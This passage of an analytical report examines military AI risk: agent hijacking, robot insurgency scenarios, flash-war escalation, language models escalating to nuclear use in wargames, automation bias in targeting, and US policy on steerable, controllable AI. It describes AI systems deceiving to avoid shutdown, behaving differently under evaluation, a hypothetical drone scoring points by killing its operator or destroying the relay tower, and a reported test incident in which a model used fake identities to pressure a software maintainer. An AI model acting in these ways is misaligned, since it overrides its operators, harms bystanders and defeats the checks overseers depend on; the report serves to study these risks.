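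The guidance describes an agent that handles purchasing for an organisation. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains all of the agent's permissions. The intruder can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. A military agent that assigns drones or orders ammunition could be compromised in the same way, and its commander would see only properly authorised requests.

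The agencies also describe failures that involve no intruder. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates, because installing them requires a restart. They add that some systems have deceived people about what they were doing, and that an agent might do so to avoid being shut down. These examples appear under "behaviour risks", next to prompt injection and poisoned data. The guidance's separate passage on "rogue agents" is about agents that an attacker has compromised, although AI-safety researchers normally use "rogue" for a system that nobody has compromised.

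The agencies recommend handling AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The advice is not binding, but an armed force that followed it strictly could not let an agent plan strikes.

### RAND's robot insurgency

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) takes hijacking much further. RAND published it as a working paper in April 2025 and in final form that September. It is mainly about civilian machines such as household robots, delivery drones and self-driving cars, and it excludes robots that a hostile country builds for its own forces. The Pentagon did not commission the study; RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and donations.

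The scenarios range from crimes by individuals to attacks by states. A criminal might use a hijacked drone to stalk someone, or hire an AI agent that takes over robots for a fee. An organised group might carry out a series of anonymous assaults. A hostile state might attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, using robots and driverless vehicles to carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles would block the roads, and locomotives would block the railway. Vermeer and colleagues estimate that such an attack would endanger the million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

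The paper's most striking claim is that a single hack or software update could turn some robots into "a kind of robot insurgency". The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025) put this claim in its headline without the original's limits. The paper describes a worst case, involving only robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. It offers no experiment or incident in which anyone hijacked robots on this scale. An attacker would also need a weakness that many different machines shared, or a way into each manufacturer's updates.

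Vermeer and colleagues describe AGI as the hijacker's tool in one passage and as the hijacker in another, and it may also be the software inside the hijacked robot. Their table of threats lists only human attackers (states, organised groups and individuals). In the text, however, "highly capable adversaries or misaligned AGI" could coordinate the attacks, and a "rogue AGI agent" appears beside a nation-state as an example of a sophisticated adversary. They also compare robots with the loss of control that AI-safety researchers fear, and call a compromised robot an "insider threat".

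This is partly reasonable, because the people near the oil tanks would face the same danger whoever gave the orders. It also puts an unfamiliar risk into terms that security officials already use. But it hides a difference in how the attack begins. A hostile state has to break into the robots, as does a rogue AI on somebody else's computers, but an AI that already runs the robots does not.

Some of the recommendations are aimed at intruders and others at AGI itself. To guard against intruders, for example, robots might accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals except from authorised sources. Other proposals would keep AGI out of robot controllers altogether, or stop it from writing or downloading them without human supervision. Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to have no more abilities than their job requires, because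 a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would require safe ways to shut robots down and create institutions to oversee robots, much as regulators oversee aviation.

They accept that these limits would make robots less useful, since the same abilities make a robot both useful and dangerous. They would ban armed, AGI-enabled robots from civilian life but not from armed forces, where a hijacker could take control of robots that already carry weapons. They also worry that if Chinese companies came to dominate the American robot market, China might be able to spy or commit sabotage through machines that Americans had bought and installed.

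### Which defences also work without a hijacker

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all seven defences below for agents in general. Only some of them depend on there being an intruder.

| Defence | Against a hijacker | Against a system that misbehaves by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | Limits what the hijacker can do | Limits what the system can do |
| Isolation from other systems | Stops an intruder from spreading | Stops errors or harmful actions from spreading |
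| Human approval for high-impact actions | Can catch a suspicious request | Can catch one too, if the reviewer sees accurate information |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Preserve traces of the intrusion | Preserve a record of what the agent did |
| Return to an earlier version | Works if that version is clean | Works if the fault is new |
| Cryptographic signatures on commands | Expose forged orders | Little help, because the system's orders are genuine |
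| Proof that the software is unmodified | Exposes tampering | Little help, because the approved software may be at fault |

Limits on what a system can do help against both dangers. An agent without access to weapons cannot fire them, whether it has been hijacked or is acting on its own. Signatures and proofs of unmodified software only establish where an order or a program came from, so they would not reveal that an agent was keeping a road closed to a friendly convoy because of an objective it learned in training. Its messages would still carry valid signatures, and its software would match the approved copy.

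Recovery also differs. After a hijacking, engineers can remove the intruder and restore the last trusted version. If the model learned the wrong objective in training, the trusted version has the same flaw. Engineers would have to retrain or replace the model, and a unit in combat may not have time for either.

Defences against intruders help against autonomous goal pursuit when the misbehaving AI is outside the system, like the rogue agent in RAND's paper. Such an AI needs stolen credentials or a false update, just as a human attacker would, so signatures and protected updates would block it unless it could break them.

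Methods for testing a system's resistance to attack also carry over only partly to testing an agent's own aims. A red team such as SABER's can show that a painted patch fools a camera. The camera will not behave better because someone is testing it, but a language-model agent might. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good result is weaker evidence of the agent's own aims than of its resistance to a particular attack. They recommend comparing an agent's reports with independent logs, which would help reveal false reports whether an intruder or the agent produced them.

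They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map how people and machines direct each other, identify actions that would be dangerous, and then look for everything that could cause them. Analysts therefore don't have to assume a particular cause at the start. For an armed drone, one dangerous action would be continuing an attack after a recall. Possible causes include a jammed link, a forged order, a software fault, and an agent that received the recall and planned how to evade it.

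## Escalation faster than people can follow

Two armed forces can lose control of a confrontation even if every weapon on both sides works as designed and nobody has hacked them. Machine-speed escalation arises from the interaction between the two sides' systems, so testing can do little to prevent it. A navy can test its own software for years without being able to run it against the enemy's until the two meet.

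### How an exchange could run away

Suppose two fleets face each other in a strait during a crisis. Both have uncrewed patrol boats and have allowed their defensive software to manoeuvre, jam and return fire without human approval.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A northern patrol boat swerves round a fishing net, towards a southern ship | An attack run |
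| 4 seconds | The southern ship points its fire-control radar at the boat | Preparation to shoot |
| 9 seconds | The northern fleet jams the radar and sends six more boats | The start of a larger attack |
| 25 seconds | The southern ship's guns sink two boats | An attack that permits return fire |
| 2 minutes | A missile from a northern shore battery hits the ship and kills eleven sailors | An attack that permits strikes on land |
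| 4 minutes | The first reports reach both headquarters | |

Each headquarters learns that the other side has attacked, and each has an accurate log that supports this. The northern report begins with the radar and the southern report with the charging boat. Evidence of the fishing net is somewhere in the boat's data, where nobody has looked yet. A radio call might have cleared up the confusion over the swerve, but it won't resolve the conflict now that eleven people have died. The commanders kept their formal authority throughout, and the software followed the rules they had given it.

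Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a step that it does not regard as an escalation but the other side does, such as jamming a radar to protect a boat. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, returns to Cold War thinking about this problem to ask whether AI increases the risk. Automation can increase it by letting several misreadings follow one another before a person has checked the first, even if no single misreading becomes more likely.

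### Flash war and the stock market

The usual name for this scenario is "flash war", a term associated with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared it to stock trading, where people "can't possibly intervene in milliseconds" and fast programs have caused sudden "flash crashes".

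The best-known crash came on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the market losses at about $1 trillion. In a joint report that September, American regulators traced the crash to a nervous market and one fund's automated order to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to a share index. The fund's program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. As in the strait, each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do.

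Those contracts stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which halt trading if a price moves too far too quickly. Scharre, who works at the think tank CNAS, pointed out in a 2018 article that "battlefields lack these fail-safes" (excerpted in CNAS, 2018).

The main weakness in the comparison is that war has no equivalent fail-safe, which makes it look worse than finance. A stock exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, so it can stop them all at once, and after the 2010 crash exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. No one has that authority over two hostile fleets, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Traders also want the market to work again, while an enemy may benefit from confusion.

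Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. High-frequency traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds at the height of the crash. Missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take hours, and both sides run out of ammunition. Escalation in milliseconds is therefore plausible mainly in jamming and cyber operations. With ships and aircraft, one side may have time to telephone the other, if someone notices the pattern and the other side answers.

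In the 2010 flash crash, many firms switched off their trading programs, which left fewer buyers and deepened the fall. A fleet that holds its fire, however, gives the enemy's software less to react to, so even a one-sided pause might slow the escalation. But an apparent attack may be real, and a fleet that waits thirty seconds to find out could lose ships. Navies automate their defences because they fear this.

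### RAND's wargame of 2020

RAND tested some of these ideas on human players before language models were of much use to military staffs. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional crisis. People made the decisions for each side, commanded both crewed and autonomous forces, and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

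The players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment as the conflict went on. According to the report, the speed of the autonomous systems then "did lead to inadvertent escalation". These findings suggest that a leader who hands more decisions to machines to look determined also gives up some of the ability to stop escalation.

Reduced human control may be part of the appeal of automation. A threat is more believable if the person making it can't easily back down, and automating the response is one way to make backing down harder. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible precisely because the systems reduce human control. If so, a government might deliberately accept some loss of control as a bargaining move. Better engineering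 would not prevent this, because the systems would be working as the government intended.

Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain may recognise that an enemy ship is deliberately holding back, but software trained to detect attacks may have no category for restraint and register only that a ship is within range.

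The study was presented as exploratory, and its recommendations included more wargames and checks on whether new weapons might cause escalation. It is evidence that people will use autonomy as a signal when given the option. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a wargame's designers decide how its machines behave.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticises most writing on AI and future war for dwelling on risk and ethics and neglecting the bargaining advantages AI may bring. It argues that ignorance of an enemy's algorithms increases the danger of escalation only once fighting has begun below the nuclear threshold. By that reasoning, the period after the first boat sinks in the strait would be more worrying than the swerve.

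### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with AI. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, describes a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models, now several generations old, made military and diplomatic decisions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they prefer.

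Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, in which the game replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action was replaced learned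 that it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, making limited strikes on the battlefield. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In 76% of games, at least one model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
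|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column represent three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in the other two. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into a full nuclear exchange.

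Nuclear threats seldom worked, as the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never used any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

The game's design explains some of this, because it gave a model playing to win good reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained "territory" in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright. Nuclear exchanges damaged both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count deaths. The prompts described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios they warned that an opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same game, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne does cite a 2024 comparison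 by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The finding about deadlines is harder to dismiss, because the scoring was the same with or without them. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Testers who saw only the open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Still, military decisions often have deadlines, and a safety test without them could miss this kind of escalation.

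The study is best read as evidence about the advice a model might give a hurried commander, and how much that advice could depend on how the question is worded. The 95% should not be read as a forecast. Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and the AI in today's command posts mostly sorts intelligence and suggests targets. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, as Payne expected. The game also did not test speed, since the models took turns and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning as they played.

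### When software frames the decision

Armed forces usually answer worries about speed by saying that a person approves each strike. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that what matters most is whether AI assists or runs the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The person approving the strikes may find this distinction much less clear than it looks on an organisation chart.

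*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes how human control could fade. At first, an AI tool collects data and makes recommendations, and the operator decides. As the tool gains autonomy, it filters the information and ranks the options before the operator sees them, and the operator's role shifts to supervision. The operator still has the right to refuse, but the pace of operations leaves little time to think, and the options the software ranked low or left out are never considered.

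The Maven Smart System, Palantir software now in use, does this kind of filtering. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported on a demonstration of it by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said that people previously did this by hand across eight or nine systems. The old method was slow, but several people handled a detection before it reached a commander, and any of them might have noticed that something was wrong.

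Annett and Giordano also worry about what happens after the strike. If the same data are used to choose a target and assess the damage, the assessment can appear to confirm a mistake. Suppose software wrongly classifies a warehouse as an arms depot. After the strike, it records that an arms depot was destroyed, and this apparent success counts in favour of its next recommendation. The essay calls the result an "illusion of precision and control".

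*Losing the Loop* refers to "measurable cognitive effects" but offers no measurements. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 remain better evidence, because investigators documented a crew that followed a computer's wrong classification. The essay also overstates the existing safeguard when it says that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every engagement. The directive's standard of appropriate human judgment is looser than that.

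Automation bias, or over-reliance on machine advice, may grow or shrink as armed forces get used to AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that knowledge and experience could make it less likely. Annett and Giordano expect the opposite, because people question a tool less once it has performed well many times. The history of the Patriot missile system favours their view. Routine success would teach operators very little about when to doubt a machine, but Horowitz could still be right if experience includes seeing it fail, for example in exercises where instructors plant errors for operators to catch.

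People also make mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He concludes that machines should not make such decisions in close combat because they compute rather than judge. But human judgment failed here because all the reports agreed. An AI system that merged them into a single confident recommendation would have made the error harder to spot. Ramos acknowledges that a system designed to look for contradictions might have prevented it.

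The same concern reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The United States used AI tools in a war with Iran that year. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed concerns including "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' central warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

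The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or an AI company, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside critics fear than of how targeting staff work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing published that June for talks at the United Nations, lists three decisions into which armed forces are bringing AI: whom to attack, what force to use, and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. If one system informs all three, a commander who checks the target against the likely civilian deaths is relying on the same software for both, so the check is not independent.

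In an earlier National Defense University essay, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose a remedy. They would give AI more freedom to gather and classify information but require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging targets. Warnings would have to reach people early enough for them to act "before consequence". Annett and Giordano accept that this takes time but argue that the delay allows better discernment, since only people can judge whether an attack is proportionate.

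Giving up speed for human approval is reasonable for a planned strike on a building, where an extra hour may do no harm. It works less well for a ship with missiles thirty seconds away, which is when commanders most want automation. Extra time also doesn't help much if the person spends it rereading the machine's own summary. Approval is a real check only if the approver has another source of information and can say no without having to justify it to the people waiting for a decision.

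### Human control of nuclear use

Governments that disagree about almost everything else in military AI largely agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The stakes are obvious, and films depicted accidental nuclear war long before modern AI. Keeping a person in charge is also easy to promise, because no government publicly says it wants a machine to make that decision.

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the same need when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and agreed that military AI should be developed prudently. It was the first time that the American and Chinese leaders had jointly said so. Their understanding is a political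 statement with no means of verification. It does not define human control, and it does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power. A proposed US law would turn the principle into a statutory ban.

The commitments also differ in scope. The American, British and French one covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which includes the warnings and advice a leader receives. The Biden–Xi understanding mentions only the decision, so a president could respect it while relying on an AI model's judgment that missiles were on their way. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a similar danger, reporting that experts brought together by RAND were concerned that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

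The time a leader has to question such advice depends partly on the country's weapons. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for better information, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes has a reason to automate its warning systems and shorten its deliberations, whatever it has promised about the final decision.

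Three American officers imagined a war that began even though both sides had kept the promise of human control. In an essay for a National Defense University journal, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) described a "flash war" on 17 May 2024, in which American and Chinese leaders authorised a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and people made the decision, but afterwards nobody, including them, was completely sure what had caused the war.

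## Autonomous goal pursuit in official documents and speeches

In most of the failures that armed forces describe, people set the goals and machines carry them out, well or badly. American officials have occasionally described a machine with goals of its own, though more freely in speeches than in binding documents.

### Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, gave the idea its best-known military name, the "terminator conundrum". In a January 2016 conversation, transcribed in Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he said engineers could already build autonomous vehicles for land, sea and air. The conundrum would arise when such a vehicle could kill and had an intelligence of its own. "How are we going to know what's in the vehicle's mind",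 he asked, presuming that anyone could build a vehicle with a mind.

The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, objected that a smart mine already explodes when it detects a certain sound. Selva replied that such weapons were "robotic, but not intelligent". An engineer writes down the signature that sets off the mine, and testers check the code until they know precisely what the mine will do. A more advanced weapon might learn the signature and then identify the target. Selva was willing to allow that, but he wanted a human to decide whether to attack.

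Selva was mainly worried about predictability. His word "mind" covers both a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank and one that recognises the bus and attacks it anyway. He was also too confident about written code, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had already shown.

By August 2016 Selva was using the phrase differently. The Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’* reported a talk at CSIS in which he applied it to adversaries who build weapons that make lethal decisions. Selva wanted to examine laws that might prevent this, but he expected that "there will be violators". Military leaders put such weapons about ten years away, or around 2026. The danger now lay much more in an enemy's intentions, which armed forces know how to plan against, than in the machine's. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's news service, still opened a report of the talk with the plot of the Terminator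 films and suggested that the idea might not be "so far-fetched".

Selva came closest to voicing the worry of AI-safety researchers at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2017. He predicted "a raucous debate" inside the Pentagon about whether to take humans out of lethal decisions, and said he would keep them in because people might otherwise unleash "a set of robots that we do not know how to control". He said this was "way off in the future" but had to be dealt with immediately.

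His reasons were mostly legal and ethical. The law of war requires attackers to act proportionately and discriminate between targets, and he did not think it reasonable to leave those judgments to a robot. He wanted a human to decide on each attack, which helps when a weapon's judgment is unreliable but is less useful against a machine that finds a way around the human.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

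In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test of an AI-enabled drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* quotes the society's summary of his talk. Hamilton said the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. It earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to, so it "killed the operator." Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

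None of this happened. According to PolitiFact, the society updated its summary on 2 June to report that Hamilton had misspoken. He now called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such simulation and told Business Insider that his remarks appeared to have been "taken out of context", which is hard to reconcile with his own explanation. The War Zone questioned whether headquarters would know about an obscure simulation at Hamilton's base, but his retraction leaves little reason to think that there was one.

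Hamilton stood by the lesson of his story, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore an argument about incentives, which simple arithmetic can test, and not evidence about any real drone.

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone carries ten missiles and faces ten air-defence sites, each worth 10 points. The operator will veto strikes on three of the sites because they stand beside houses. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and scores 70 points, losing 10 for each veto. If it fires one missile at the operator first, it receives no vetoes and destroys nine sites with the other nine missiles, scoring 90 points.

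| What the drone does | Attacks unless vetoed, no penalty | Attacks unless vetoed, 50-point penalty for harming the operator | Attacks only with approval, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Attacks the operator first | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Destroys the communication tower first | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Each veto denies the drone 10 points. Attacking the operator removes the veto but uses one missile, also worth 10 points, so it raises the score whenever the vetoes would take away more than 10 points plus the penalty for harming the operator. The gain from attacking therefore grows with the number of vetoes. With no penalty, two vetoes are enough for attacking to raise the score. With a penalty of 50, attacking lowers the score if the operator vetoes three sites, but if the operator vetoes seven, obeying earns 30 points and attacking earns 40.

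The penalty also does not protect the tower, which nobody thought to include. *Be Nice to Your Drone*, an article on the aviation website Fear of Landing, points out that in Hamilton's version, training the drone not to kill its operator does not change its objective. Each new penalty blocks one way to earn the extra 20 points but leaves the others open.

In the last column, the drone needs the operator's approval for every attack. Killing the operator or cutting the link then gains it nothing, so Hamilton's story requires a drone that may attack when the operator doesn't respond. Designers have a military reason to allow this, since an enemy could otherwise stop the drone by jamming it. Requiring approval still leaves some incentive to get around the operator, because a drone that could forge the approval would destroy all ten sites and score 100.

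Designers could instead award 10 points for each veto the drone obeys, which would make obedience worth 100. But the drone could then earn points by proposing targets it expected the operator to refuse.

Even with an incentive to attack the operator or the tower, the drone would have to connect its lost points with the operator's messages, know where the operator or the tower was, and use a missile now for a higher score later. It would also need to be allowed to fire at things other than air-defence sites. The War Zone asked why the designers would merely deduct points for attacking friendly forces when geofencing, which bars a drone from set areas, might have prevented such attacks. It also asked what had happened to the kill switch.

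A drone that learned by trial and error would have to discover by chance during training, probably many times, that attacking its operator could raise its score. Its programmers would therefore have to build a simulation in which a missile could hit the operator and the score kept rising afterwards. This was a good reason to doubt Hamilton's story in 2023. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an agent based on a large language model could behave this way, because such an agent can reason about radio masts and chains of command from what it has read, which quite possibly includes accounts of Hamilton's drone.

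### "Steerability" and "controllability"

President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires them to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions of the first two terms would also fit ordinary machinery: reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means maintaining that performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.

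The other two, steerability and controllability, are newer to military policy. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to "take corrective action as needed". These definitions come close to what AI-safety researchers call alignment and control. The words "internal behavior" matter most because Directive 3000.09 judges a weapon mainly by what it hits. A drone that had learned the wrong objective could therefore satisfy testers as long as it hit the right targets, but under NSPM-11 it would arguably still not be steerable.

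Neither definition mentions a system that resists, as Sahoo's agent does when it acknowledges an order and then neutralises it. Its commander monitored it and took corrective action, and so might count it as controllable on a loose reading, even though the correction had no effect. The memorandum's definition of AI incident response has a similar gap. It covers performance degradation and lost or leaked data, with "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks" as its examples, but an agent that pursues the wrong objective very well has not obviously degraded.

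The definition of steerability also leaves open who sets the objectives. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the standard as requiring AI to be "steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts". This reading is sensible and combines the soldier's idea of control with the safety researcher's, but the definitions mention neither commanders nor drift. Steerability would also suit a customer who simply wants a model to drop values that its maker gave it. The requirement for steerable AI is followed by a far more specific sentence about companies and adversaries that could disable a system.

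NSPM-11 also directs agencies to prioritise research into steerability and controllability, which suggests that engineers do not yet know how to guarantee either. The memorandum therefore requires designers to aim for properties that are still partly research problems.

### "Imperfect alignment" in the January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from its secretary. The memorandum tells senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

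If this sentence is about AI alignment, it is remarkable, because it acknowledges the central worry of safety researchers and ranks it below being slow. But the strategy never defines alignment. The sentence appears in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, and elsewhere the memorandum uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that match other policies. The secretary may have meant only that offices should not wait until they all agree. The AI meaning seems somewhat more likely, since the document is about fielding the newest models. On either reading, the strategy does not estimate the risks it compares.

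Other instructions in the strategy affect autonomous goal pursuit, however that sentence is interpreted. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers". One of the department's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These agents would be able to act in many more ways than a missile can.

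### The committee on AGI

The U.S. Congress assigned the longer-term question to the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which it required the defence secretary to establish by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who holds Selva's old post, are to lead it. The committee includes the services' second-ranking officers and must meet at least every three months until its legal mandate expires at the end of 2027.

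The committee's duties relate to autonomous goal pursuit but don't mention it by name. The committee must assess how people could override advanced AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls", and propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". It must also analyse the threat from adversaries who use AGI and develop defences against it. None of these duties covers what the Pentagon should do if its own system works against an override. The committee could consider this as part of risk mitigation, but the law doesn't require it to.

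Politicians have so far pressed the committee about rivals. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported in March that Senator Jim Banks wanted the committee to identify China's top AI influencers, examine the country's security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage a frontier model. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study AGI's implications for national security. Because the law doesn't define AGI, the committee could spend several meetings deciding whether a model qualifies while less capable agents were already causing problems.

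### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026, one such agent proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute was measuring the hacking ability of six models and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change and stopped the tests.

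UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the actions included creating fake online identities to manipulate people. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code and the institute found no harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

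Much like Hamilton's operator, the maintainer blocked a system from completing its task by refusing. Mythos 5 tried to get around the refusal by deceit. The comparison is limited because the maintainer had no authority over the model, and the institute's staff, who did, were able to stop it.

The institute bears some of the responsibility. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet and, as Axios reported, had not told them to stay off it. The institute said, according to The Record, that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the conduct "to some degree". In August it was unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

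A model that believes it is in a game may not be choosing to harm anyone. This could explain four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, in which an outside evaluator told Claude during tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic acknowledged in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that the British case was different because the internet access was intentional.

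In October, UK AISI tested the innocent explanation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's review that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

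Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Better training may explain the drop in attacks, or the models may attack less when they identify the situation as a test. A commander would want to know which explanation is right, because a real operation might not look like a test.

### From software agents to weapons

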